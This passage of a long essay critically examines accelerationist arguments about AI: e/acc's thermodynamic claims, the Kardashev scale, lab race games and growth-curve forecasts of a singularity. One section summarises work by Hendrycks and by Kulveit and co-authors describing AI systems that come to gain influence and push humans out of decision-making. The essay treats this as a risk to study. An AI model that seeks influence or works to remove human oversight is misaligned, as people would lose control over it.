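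Huxley blamed part of the confusion on the word "fittest", which sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere grew cold again, he said, the fittest survivors might be lichens and microscopic algae, and nobody would call that an improvement. He concluded that moral progress depends on combating the struggle for existence, which he called the "cosmic process", rather than imitating it. Caring for the sick is one way a society combats it.

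One can accept Huxley's objection without sharing his gloomy view of nature. A builder needs to know that gravity pulls things down, but she has no duty to help them fall. Similarly, an accurate theory of where matter tends to go would help people plan, but they would still have to decide what to plan for.

Beff and bayeslord appear to cross this gap by replacing "entropy" with "utility". They write that matter captures free energy and converts it "to more entropy", but in describing the aim of e/acc, they write that civilisations convert free energy "to utility". Entropy is a physical quantity, which a forest fire produces in large amounts, while utility means usefulness to someone. The *Notes* contain no argument that the two increase together.

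### Verdon's replies

Verdon gives a fuller defence in his interview with Hsu. His opponents, he says, often want to maximise pleasure and minimise suffering, but neither is an objective quantity in physics. He regards pain as a rough signal that one's survival, or the survival of one's genes or ideas, is in danger. He says a society that aimed at pleasure might end up with slot machines, drugs and virtual reality. He would rather aim at persistence, which he thinks the signal stands for, and measure progress by the free energy a civilisation captures to maintain itself and grow. He compares critics who find this too inhuman to people who scolded Galileo for saying that the Earth was not the centre of the universe.

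He has a point about pleasure, and many philosophers who reject e/acc would agree that a life on drugs in a headset is not a good one. But a quantity can be objectively measurable without being good. A civilisation's mass can be measured, for example, but a civilisation would not be more admirable for being heavier. If pain mattered only as a warning of death, it would be hard to explain why doctors should relieve it in a patient who is certain to recover. Galileo used observations to correct a mistake about where the Earth is, but observations like his could not settle whether human suffering matters.

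Persistence and energy capture can also conflict. Photosynthetic bacteria have lasted for more than two billion years without technology, while a civilisation that burned through its fuel quickly might not last a thousand. Verdon thinks anything that doesn't change will eventually die out because environments change. That may be true of civilisations, but bacteria have survived by changing in ways that did not make them more intelligent.

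He measures whole civilisations on the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) defines a Type I civilisation as one that uses all the energy available on its planet, a Type II as one that uses the whole output of its star, and a Type III as one that uses that of its galaxy. Carl Sagan later added values between the types with the formula *K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6)/10, where *P* is power in watts. Each increase of 0.1 in *K* is a tenfold increase in power.

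*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) places humanity at about 0.73 on the Kardashev scale, but *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that Type I requires about 500 times as much power as humanity uses now. If energy use grew by 2% a year, reaching Type I would take a little over three centuries. The scale doesn't guarantee this growth, and according to *Kardashev's Conundrum*, a straight line fits the record so far about as well as an exponential curve. If growth were linear, Type II would be extremely far away.

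The scale also doesn't measure what the energy is used for. *Kardashev's Conundrum* objects that a civilisation that wastes its power ranks as high as one that does sophisticated computing with it. This is awkward for Verdon, whose company is trying to make AI use much less energy. He admires the human brain because it runs on 20 watts, while he guesses that a leading AI model may need about a megawatt. A more efficient chip counts as progress on the Kardashev scale only if people use the savings to run more chips or to help capture more energy some other way. Verdon expects both, but he is then valuing what the chips do as well as how much energy is used.

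He tells young engineers to follow the "Kardashev gradient" by choosing the work that does most to move civilisation up the scale. Lapczynski (2026) argues that gravity, the speed of light and the limits of the observable universe together rule out unlimited expansion and push very advanced civilisations towards compactness. Civilisation may still have a great deal of room to grow before it reaches those limits. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that humanity could support between 100 million and 10 billion equivalents of a human brain if it devoted all its present power to computing and left none for anything else.

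Verdon's other authority is Friston, whose theory he also uses to explain hyperstition. Friston holds that a living thing tries to avoid sensations that its model of the world makes improbable. Surprisal measures this improbability and equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the sensation's probability under the model. Surprisal is hard for a living thing to calculate, so according to *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) it instead minimises variational free energy, which is easier to calculate and never smaller than surprisal. It can do this by revising its model or by acting. For example, a person who expects to be warm but feels cold can put on a coat.

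Variational free energy is a statistical quantity, named for its mathematical similarity to the thermodynamic free energy in fuel or sunlight. In Friston's theory, living things minimise it, whereas Verdon wants civilisation to capture as much thermodynamic free energy as possible. He says that the two are "correlated", and sometimes they are, because an animal that predicts well finds more food. But a hibernating bear avoids unpleasant surprises by using very little energy. To use Friston's theory to support climbing the Kardashev scale, Verdon would have to show that better prediction generally requires a growing supply of power.

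Friston's principle is also a weak basis for predicting that anything will last. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* states that if a system keeps its structure over time, we can model it as if it were minimising variational free energy. A bacterium, a monastery and a galactic empire could all fit that description for as long as they survived, but we couldn't use it to predict which of them would survive.

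Verdon told Hsu in mid-2026 that he had teamed up with people from Friston's laboratory and that they would publish their work, including peer-reviewed papers. None appears to have come out by early October 2026, but a few months is a short time in academic publishing, so the delay is no evidence against him. For now, the link between Friston's theory and the Kardashev scale rests on what Verdon has said in interviews.

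## The argument from competition between firms and states

Verdon says that if some people refuse to build more powerful AI, others will build it and leave them behind. This argument depends on competition and doesn't require thermodynamics. If more capable AI gives its owner an advantage in business or war, rivals have to match it or lose. Unless some authority can bind all of them, one will build a more powerful system, the others will have to follow, and the cycle will repeat. The process could end in a singularity that none of the participants wanted.

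### "Accelerate or die"

Verdon's slogan summarises this argument. In his interview with Verdon, Hsu described a world of two regions, one that slows AI down and one that lets it "rip". He expected the fast region to dominate and the slow one to become irrelevant, and Verdon agreed. Hsu concluded that the doomers need a world government, because even Singapore, if left out, could go on building AI and win. He compared the result to Frank Herbert's *Dune*, set in a civilisation that once fought a war against thinking machines and now kills anyone who builds one.

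Land's techno-capital works in much the same way, but it doesn't depend on anybody following a slogan. A company that spends its profits on better machines can undersell one that doesn't, so after a few decades most surviving companies are ones that reinvested. States that tax those companies can afford better weapons than states that don't. This happens whatever the owners and generals want, because rivals will replace those who fall behind.

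Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize apply the argument to jobs. A person using a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a company with a thousand cleaning robots could clean a thousand rooms at once without any workers. The group expects firms that only assist their workers to lose to firms that replace them, and any nation that rejects AI to fall far behind the rest of the world.

"Accelerate or die" is literally true only if the leaders in a technology gain an advantage so large and lasting that latecomers can't recover. A firm may go bankrupt if its rivals get ahead, but a country that adopts a technology ten years late usually survives and buys it from the leaders.

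More capable AI also helps its owner only if the owner can control it. A lab that built a superintelligence before its competitors and then lost control of it would face a disaster instead of gaining an advantage. Competition can explain why labs take steps they expect to survive, but it leads them to take a fatal step only if they misjudge the danger or believe a rival is about to take that step anyway.

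Verdon himself doubts that competition decides everything. He told Hsu that Anthropic is obsessed with creating a single dominant AI "even though that's not what the market wants". If he is right, the convictions of a lab's leaders can determine what it builds, at least while investors fund it.

### A game between two labs

A simple game shows when rivals end up racing. Two labs each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. In each cell, the first number is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's.

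| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If lab B holds back, lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both labs race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

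Now suppose that haste gives a lone racer an even chance of an accident that wipes out its gains. Its expected payoff falls from 4 to 2. A lab whose rival is holding back then does better to hold back too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. If both labs are racing, though, neither has a reason to stop alone, because its payoff would fall from 1 to 0.

Each lab's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. A should therefore hold back if *p* is greater than one half. Two labs with the same fears about AI could behave in opposite ways because one trusts its rival to hold back and the other doesn't.

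A race might also ruin both labs. If each gets −1 when both race but a lone racer still gets 4, each lab wants to race only if the other doesn't. One lab then builds the AI while the other holds back, so the technology arrives without a race. If a lone racer gets only 2 and both labs still get −1 when they race together, each lab does better to hold back whatever the other does.

Accelerationists and doomers disagree about how dangerous haste is, so they disagree about which of these games the labs are playing. The argument from competition can't resolve this disagreement, because its conclusion depends on which game it is. Labs also act on their own payoffs rather than the world's. A company that would keep the profits of success but share the danger with eight billion other people may expect a payoff of 4 where humanity should expect a loss. This makes racing more likely than the danger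 alone would suggest, but it also means a government could discourage racing by making companies pay for the harm they cause.

### Inspection and repeated play

In the prisoner's dilemma, A gains nothing from seeing what B is doing, because A would race in any case. Inspection helps if someone can punish a racer. Suppose a lab caught racing pays a fine of 2, and inspectors catch it with probability *q*. The expected fine is 2*q*, and racing brings a lab 1 more than holding back, whatever its rival does, so both labs do better to hold back if inspectors catch racers more than half the time. When a lone racer gets only 2, the labs don't need the fine. If A holds back first and B can see it, B will hold back too, because it then gets 3 instead of 2.

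Rivals can also punish each other if they meet repeatedly. Suppose each round of the prisoner's dilemma has a probability *d* of being followed by another, and each lab holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. A lab that races first gains 1 immediately (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in each later round (1 instead of 3). It can expect *d*/(1 − *d*) later rounds, so racing first lowers its expected total if *d* is greater than 1/3. If the rival takes an extra round to notice, *d* has to be above about 0.58. Racing in every round is also stable, so repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

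How well this describes AI depends on how suddenly AI improves. If the first lab to start an intelligence explosion gained a permanent lead, its rivals would have no later chance to punish it. But Verdon expects slower progress, which would give rivals plenty of time to notice and respond to each other's moves. That weakens his case that they cannot agree to slow down. His prediction that America and China would secretly break a pause rests on an estimate of how easily each could catch the other cheating and what the cheater would lose.

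The argument is also stronger when there are more rivals. If each of twenty labs independently had a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all twenty would do so is only 36%. For three labs, it is 86%. "Someone will build it" is therefore much more convincing for a technology that people can make in a basement than for one that needs enormous data centres, and even less convincing if the few who can afford those data centres watch one another and coordinate.

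### Racing with fewer precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a more detailed model to work out how careful the racers would be. Each of *n* teams is given a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. It succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins to 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

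Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same *s*. A team that trims its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain *seε*/*μ* equals the cost *ε*/*n* when

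*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

When *μ* = 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top. Two teams with maximum enmity then settle at *s* = ½, a 50% chance of disaster. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

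Surprisingly, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams learn how capable they are, whether each learns only its own capability or also its rival's. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead. So information about a rival's progress may be harmful, though it can be useful to know whether the rival is keeping an agreement. An inspector could in principle report whether a team is complying without revealing its progress.

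Some team always builds the AI in this model, because no team can opt out. The model therefore assumes that AI arrives, so it cannot be cited as evidence that AI must arrive. It is evidence against a fixed outcome, since the same technology can be safe or very dangerous depending on how the teams regard each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between rivals, sharing discoveries, merging projects, and favouring kinds of research in which recklessness brings little advantage.

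Verdon wants open-source AI to spread power among more competitors. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is a large gap in capability, because whoever was ahead could predict and dominate everyone else. In the model, though, extra teams usually make a disaster more likely. The exception is when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because a larger field is then more likely to have a strong and therefore careful winner. But the model covers only accidents. It leaves out the possibility that a careful winner becomes a tyrant, which is what Verdon fears, so it can't show that he is wrong to want more competitors.

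### Inventions made more than once

Sociologists have studied whether someone else will build what one inventor refuses to build. Their evidence comes from cases in which several people invented the same thing independently. Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922) and concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor, though nobody can know in advance what it will be. Robert Merton later wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that such cases suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers turn to the problem.

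Barnett and colleagues use the same kind of evidence. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The technology writer Kelly (2010) reasons that if such cases are typical, replaying history would produce much the same inventions in much the same order.

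But a list of such cases can't show how typical they are. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that the compilers did not survey all inventions to see what share had more than one inventor. Merton thought single discoveries were the exceptions that needed explaining, since many researchers stop work when they hear that someone else has succeeded. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because it can explain a discovery by one person as easily as a discovery by two. A list also can't include things that people could have invented but never did.

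Even so, the evidence is fairly strong that one person's refusal would not delay an obvious next step for long. This fits badly with Verdon's belief that his kind of chip might have taken another twenty years without him. The evidence is much weaker that a refusal by governments would also fail to cause a long delay. Hall and Héroult both lived in industrial countries that rewarded inventors with patents, and nobody was trying to stop either of them. Their success shows what happens when two people have the same knowledge and incentives, whereas supporters of a pause want to change the incentives.

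In an example from AI, Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and the short gap suggests that labs quickly use whatever computing power they can get. But that computing power existed because people decided to design and buy chips, so this precondition didn't arise independently of what people wanted.

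They also compare the Spain of Hernán Cortés with the Aztec Empire he reached in 1519. The two societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, cities laid out in grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. But the Aztecs had no iron tools or gunpowder, and although people in ancient Mexico made small wheeled figures, they had no carts. If societies do follow one path, they can be thousands of years apart on it. The comparison is better evidence that falling behind is dangerous, though Cortés also owed his victory to smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies.

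### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) carefully defended the view that technology develops in a fixed order. He started from Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. Heilbroner thought the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill, hydroelectric power after steam, and nuclear power after electricity.

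Simultaneous invention was one piece of his evidence. He also noted that technology seldom leaps ahead, since nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to extract power from the atom in 1700. His third piece of evidence was that scientists can often predict technology's general direction twenty-five or even fifty years ahead. He admitted that none of this was proof.

He offered two explanations for the order. People can't build something until someone understands how it could work and they have the skills and industries to make it. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy. James Watt and Matthew Boulton needed workshops that could cast large iron cylinders accurately, and even then they struggled to make the pistons fit. Many industries have to develop together, which requires capital that societies accumulate slowly.

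Those constraints explain why a technology can't come early, but not why it must come at all. A child has to learn to walk before learning to ski, but plenty of people never ski. Heilbroner recognized this, and he claimed a fixed sequence only for societies that want to develop technology for production. Many societies have not wanted to, or have stopped. He concluded that technological determinism was a problem of a particular period, in which capitalism had set off technical change before anyone had built institutions capable of guiding it. On that view, the controls that Land thinks have failed may not exist yet.

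Heilbroner was more cautious about technology's effects on society. Factories need workers who arrive on time and managers to supervise them, but the Soviet Union ran factories without capitalists. He predicted that computers would bring technicians and bureaucrats, but said nobody could tell whether a capitalist or a commissar would be in charge. *Water Above the Ocean* gives the example of rice, which needs irrigation that someone has to fund and control. If a technology determines only part of how people live together, the rest remains open even when the technology is unavoidable.

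### Missile guidance and the long run

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about the future of AI are largely philosophical disagreements about how technology changes. Historians and sociologists have debated this for decades, and many of them give chance and politics a far larger role than Heilbroner did.

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that rivalry with the Soviet Union did not make accurate American nuclear missiles inevitable, although the case seems to fit the competition argument perfectly. During the Cold War, the missiles became accurate enough to land within a few hundred metres of a target after flying across the world, but people inside the United States had to fight for that accuracy. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT promoted guidance by gyroscopes and accelerometers when other methods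 were available. Air Force officers who wanted to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos demanded greater accuracy, while the Navy first designed its Polaris missiles mainly to retaliate against cities, which are much easier to hit.

MacKenzie concluded that a technological trend often continues partly because people expect it to and invest accordingly, as the chip-makers did with their roadmaps. His book is good evidence that competition doesn't determine which technologies rivals must match, since two branches of the same armed forces faced the same enemy but wanted different missiles. A determinist could reply that the Navy deployed the highly accurate Trident II in 1990, so politics may only have delayed its move to accurate missiles. MacKenzie would answer that the Navy's change of mind was political too.

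The political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to reconcile the two sides in "On Technological Determinism" (2015), arguing that both can be right at different scales. A researcher will see arguments, accidents and personal ambition in one laboratory over ten years, but may see a pattern across many societies over several centuries, because military and economic competition eliminates societies that fail to adopt what works. Dafoe calls this mechanism "military-economic adaptationism".

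Japan is a good example of how a stronger state can make it dangerous for a weaker one to refuse foreign technology. Its rulers restricted contact with the outside world for more than two hundred years, until American warships arrived in 1853 and forced them to open their ports. Within about twenty years Japan had a new government, a conscript army and a railway.

Dafoe's mechanism supports the argument from competition better than parallel invention does, because it explains why a whole society might be unable to refuse a technology. But it works by eliminating or frightening societies that lag behind, which takes time, so we can infer little from it about the next twenty years. It also requires rivals outside any agreement to abstain. If every country capable of building superintelligence agreed not to, none of them would face an enemy that had it. The pressure would come only from cheats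 and newcomers, and whether the agreement survived would depend on whether its members could find them in time.

### Accepting the argument and fearing the result

Some of the people most worried about AI accept much of this argument. In his 2023 paper "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans," Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, points out that natural selection needs only variation, a way to pass traits from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread, so it can happen without genes. AI systems could meet all three conditions, because developers make many versions, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that customers prefer.

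Hendrycks expects companies and armies to favour AI that gets results over AI that is considerate. Suppose one company's AI asks a manager before every important decision and a competitor's AI doesn't. If the competitor is faster and cheaper, the first company will be under pressure to take the manager out of these decisions. After many such choices, the most widespread systems may be the ones best at gaining influence, even if no engineer intended that. This evolutionary process worries Hendrycks, but Beff and bayeslord find evolution reassuring.

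"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes how people could lose control without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI can do the work and supply the revenue, that need shrinks. A country that kept people in these roles for their own sake would risk falling behind one that didn't, and the same pressure would apply in business and culture. In the Foundation for American Innovation post, Hammond similarly fears that AI will pull civilisation into a state "that no one individually intended".

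These writers' advice is the opposite of the accelerationists'. Hendrycks recommends designing AI systems' motives carefully, limiting what the systems can do, and creating institutions that reward cooperation. Kulveit and his co-authors want researchers to measure how much influence people still have and governments to protect it. These measures would be pointless if competition were irresistible. The writers treat competition as a strong pressure that people can reduce by changing the payoffs, and the two-lab game supports no stronger claim.

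Verdon shares some of their fear of competition. He told Hsu that if each country had its own all-powerful AI, the rivalry between them could lead to "some pretty big wars", and he thinks many smaller AIs would have no reason to fight on that scale. Hendrycks and Kulveit give reason to doubt that having many AIs is enough, because the pressure to replace the manager comes from competitors, and a market with a thousand AI companies would have plenty of those.

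## The argument from historical growth curves

Competition may keep AI improving, but it doesn't determine when a singularity would happen. Some people try to estimate the date from past growth. If population, economic output or computing power has followed the same curve for centuries, they extend that curve into the future. This works only if the record is accurate and whatever produced the curve continues to operate.

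### Linear, exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

One equation produces three of the curves:

d*x*/d*t* = *kx*ᵖ

Here *x* is the growing quantity, *k* is a positive constant, and *p* measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. If *p* is 0, *x* gains the same amount every year, which is linear growth. If *p* is 1, it gains the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If *p* is above 1, the percentage rises as *x* grows, which is hyperbolic growth.

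Each doubling takes 2¹⁻ᵖ times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes ten years:

| *p* | First three doublings, in years | When *x* becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 20, 40 | Never |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10 | Never |
| 1.5 | 10, 7.1, 5 | After about 34 years |
| 2 | 10, 5, 2.5 | After 20 years |

Doubling times keep shortening by a constant factor only when *p* is above 1, and this produces a finite-time singularity. Starting from *x*₀, *x* reaches infinity after a time of 1/[(*p* − 1)*kx*₀ᵖ⁻¹].

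Logistic growth also needs a ceiling, *M*:

d*x*/d*t* = *kx*(1 − *x*/*M*)

While *x* is far below *M*, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As *x* approaches *M*, growth slows to zero, which gives the curve its S shape. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, calculated that when the logistic curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15% higher. At 1% of the ceiling the gap is 1%, so no one can tell from a record with errors of a few per cent whether there is a ceiling a hundred times higher.

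### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

The best-known test of hyperbolic growth is a 1960 article in *Science*, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. They gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)⁰·⁹⁹

*N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. In the growth equation, *p* is about 2. The typical error was around 7%, but *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* still describes the fit as extremely accurate. To explain the fit, the three reasoned that most animals compete for food as their numbers rise, but people can talk to one another and cooperate, so a larger population might live better and grow faster.

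| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| Early October 2026 | 1.7 trillion | 8.3 billion |

Population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* But the growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, as Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. By 2020 the formula required population to grow by 14% a year, but it was growing by about 1%.

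*End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post on the model, attributes its failure to the missing limit on resources. That is a reasonable objection to any curve that goes to infinity, but it doesn't explain why population growth slowed, since food per person was rising at the time. As countries became richer and healthier, more girls went to school, contraception spread, and couples chose to have fewer children. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and now have a little over two. The formula depended on better living conditions leading to faster population growth, a relationship that had roughly held for two thousand years before it reversed.

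Von Foerster and his two colleagues dated the end of the world to a Friday the 13th, but they would not have been surprised to see population growth depart from their curve. They argued that people, who already controlled much of their environment, could also control their own numbers, and they proposed a "peoplo-stat" that would hold families to just over two children. Some governments, above all China's, did force couples to have fewer children, but birth rates also fell steeply in countries that used no force.

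They also calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own error at about ten years. The population growth rate peaked only eight years after they published, although such shrinking errors can make a predicted date look real.

Other curves fit much the same data. *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable match by moving doomsday to about 2100 and changing the exponent to 1.17. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, uses estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that growth was exponential at first, doubling about every two thousand years, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. His hyperbola reaches infinity in 2030, four years from the date predicted in 1960. Nobody expects an infinite population in either year, so two fits can agree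 closely on the date of an event that won't happen.

### From population to economic output

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a fuller theory of hyperbolic growth. In his model, every person has the same chance of a useful idea, and everyone can use an idea once someone has it. Better ideas produce more food, more food supports more people, and more people have more ideas. If population always grows until food is scarce, its growth rate is proportional to its size, so *p* is again 2.

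Kremer supported this with a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated five regions from one another: Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania, and tiny Flinders Island. By 1500 the largest of these regions had the most advanced technology and Tasmania had some of the simplest, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. The pattern fits his theory, but it rests on only five regions, which also differed in their crops and animals. Kremer didn't expect an infinite population, because in his model people have fewer children once they are rich enough.

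Growth in output has slowed less than growth in population, so the world economy is a better candidate for a curve that is still rising. Roodman studied it for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know whether AI might transform the economy. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (four million people living on a subsistence income of $400 a year) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. He estimates *p* at about 1.55. He also added random shocks to the growth equation to represent events such as plagues and wars, and simulated thousands of possible histories.

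In his simulations starting from 2019, half of the economies become infinite by 2047, and he gives a 95% range of 16 years either side. In the model, the probability that an economy never explodes is 1 in 10⁶⁹. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, says that explosion is "essentially inevitable" on this fit.

Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite. He calculated his tiny probability without including the chance that the equation is wrong.

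The equation does not fit the last two centuries well. When Roodman fitted it to earlier data and used it to predict later output, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of his simulations, so the Industrial Revolution was more abrupt than the curve implies. All four of his data points since 1990 were lower than predicted. He also found that a small change to the model, adding natural resources that growth uses up, could cause a collapse after the explosion. He concludes that the world economy is unstable over long periods and could go up or down dramatically, which is a much weaker claim than a singularity in 2047.

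Conventional growth theory rules out explosive growth by assumption. In Robert Solow's model from the 1950s, technology improves at a constant rate however much a society spends on research. Roodman instead lets societies invest some of their output in better technology. In his example, labour, capital, skills and technology all double in one generation. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output quadruples. The next generation can then invest four times as much, which triples every input and multiplies output by nine.

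This loop depends on people as well as ideas. If ideas get harder to find, it takes a growing number of researchers to keep technology improving at a steady rate. For most of history, more output led to more people, but rich societies now use it in other ways. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this change explains both the long acceleration and the roughly steady growth in income per person that the leading economies have had for 150 years.

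AI could restart the feedback loop if machines did the research and extra output went into building more machines. Roodman thinks AI is the most likely cause of another growth explosion. The case for an economic singularity therefore depends on whether AI can do this work and whether people choose to build and use it, and we can't tell either from the growth record of ten thousand years of farming and trade.

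### Doubts about the ancient data

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, who researches the long-term effects of AI, re-examined the early figures. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Archaeological data gave little support to a hyperbolic trend, and the most reliable series were slightly at odds with it. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution but thinks this could just as well have been a single jump from a slow rate to a fast one.

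In a long reply under his post, a commenter agrees that the ancient figures are poor but argues that discarding them also removes evidence against steady acceleration. The commenter also argues that a model of separate exponential phases, with jumps between them, has more adjustable numbers than a single accelerating curve, so it ought to fit better, and a better fit is weaker evidence for it. The commenter adds that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, the period with the best data. The blog post *A note on historical economic growth* also favors acceleration, though its author calls the fit ambiguous and is far from confident.

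This dispute matters less for forecasting than it might seem. If growth made a single jump in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, no long-run trend ever pointed to 2047. If growth accelerated for ten thousand years, it has been below that trend for several decades. A commenter in another forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, estimates that the recent slowdown alone should push Roodman's date back by at least 20 to 40 years.

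### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, asked what we should see in ordinary economic statistics if a singularity were on its way. He defined a singularity modestly, as economic growth of more than 20% a year.

In his model, growth depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, especially labour. If they can do so easily, they take over a growing share of production until the economy consists mainly of computers making computers. If they can't, human work remains a bottleneck, and growth slows to the pace of the tasks computers can't do. In one simulation, computers replace labour fairly easily and improve by 10% a year, but growth still takes about 70 years to become explosive.

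| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Unclear |
| Productivity growth rises | No: it peaked in the 1950s and has been slow since 1970 |
| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income | Yes, but the share would not reach the critical level until about 2100 |
| The stock of capital grows faster than output | No |
| Computers, software and similar assets form a rising share of capital | Yes, but more than a century from the critical level |
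| Poor statistics hide fast productivity growth outside the computer industry | No |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He reached the same conclusion in the version he published in 2021, using slightly different tests. In one of them, he checked whether wage growth was accelerating and found that it was slowing.

These results are good evidence that an economic singularity was not under way in the years he studied. They are weaker evidence about the future, because most of his data end by 2014, before the boom in generative AI and the data centres that run it. In his simulation, growth stays unremarkable for decades before it takes off. He got his dates of a century or more away by extending slow trends linearly, which is risky when the question is whether those trends will accelerate.

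### Kurzweil's law and his milestones

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, applies one growth curve to computers, technology in general and the evolution of life. He argues that evolution uses the products of each stage to create the next, so progress speeds up. Success also attracts more resources, so the acceleration itself increases. He calls the result "double" exponential growth. At the time, he thought the rate of progress was doubling every decade, and he expected the twenty-first century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000.

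*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil as claiming that this trend proves the singularity "not just likely but inevitable". Yet even if the law is true, the curve has no singular point. A double exponential satisfies d*x*/d*t* = *kx* ln *x*, so its growth rate rises for ever, but *x* is finite on every date. Kurzweil himself writes that, mathematically, "the growth rates remain finite", and that progress will only look infinite to people with unenhanced brains.

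Kurzweil's best evidence came from 49 calculators and computers built during the twentieth century. The computing speed that a given sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. But the acceleration didn't last. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-founded Mechanize, studied 470 graphics processors, the chips that now run most AI. In 2022 they reported that performance per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. This is still very fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth, and slower than the rates Kurzweil measured after 1950.

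Kurzweil expects each technology to reach its limits eventually and a new one to replace it. Integrated circuits were the fifth computing technology in his series, after gears, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Four replacements are a fair reason to expect another, but Modis replies that a chain of small S-curves can itself form a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

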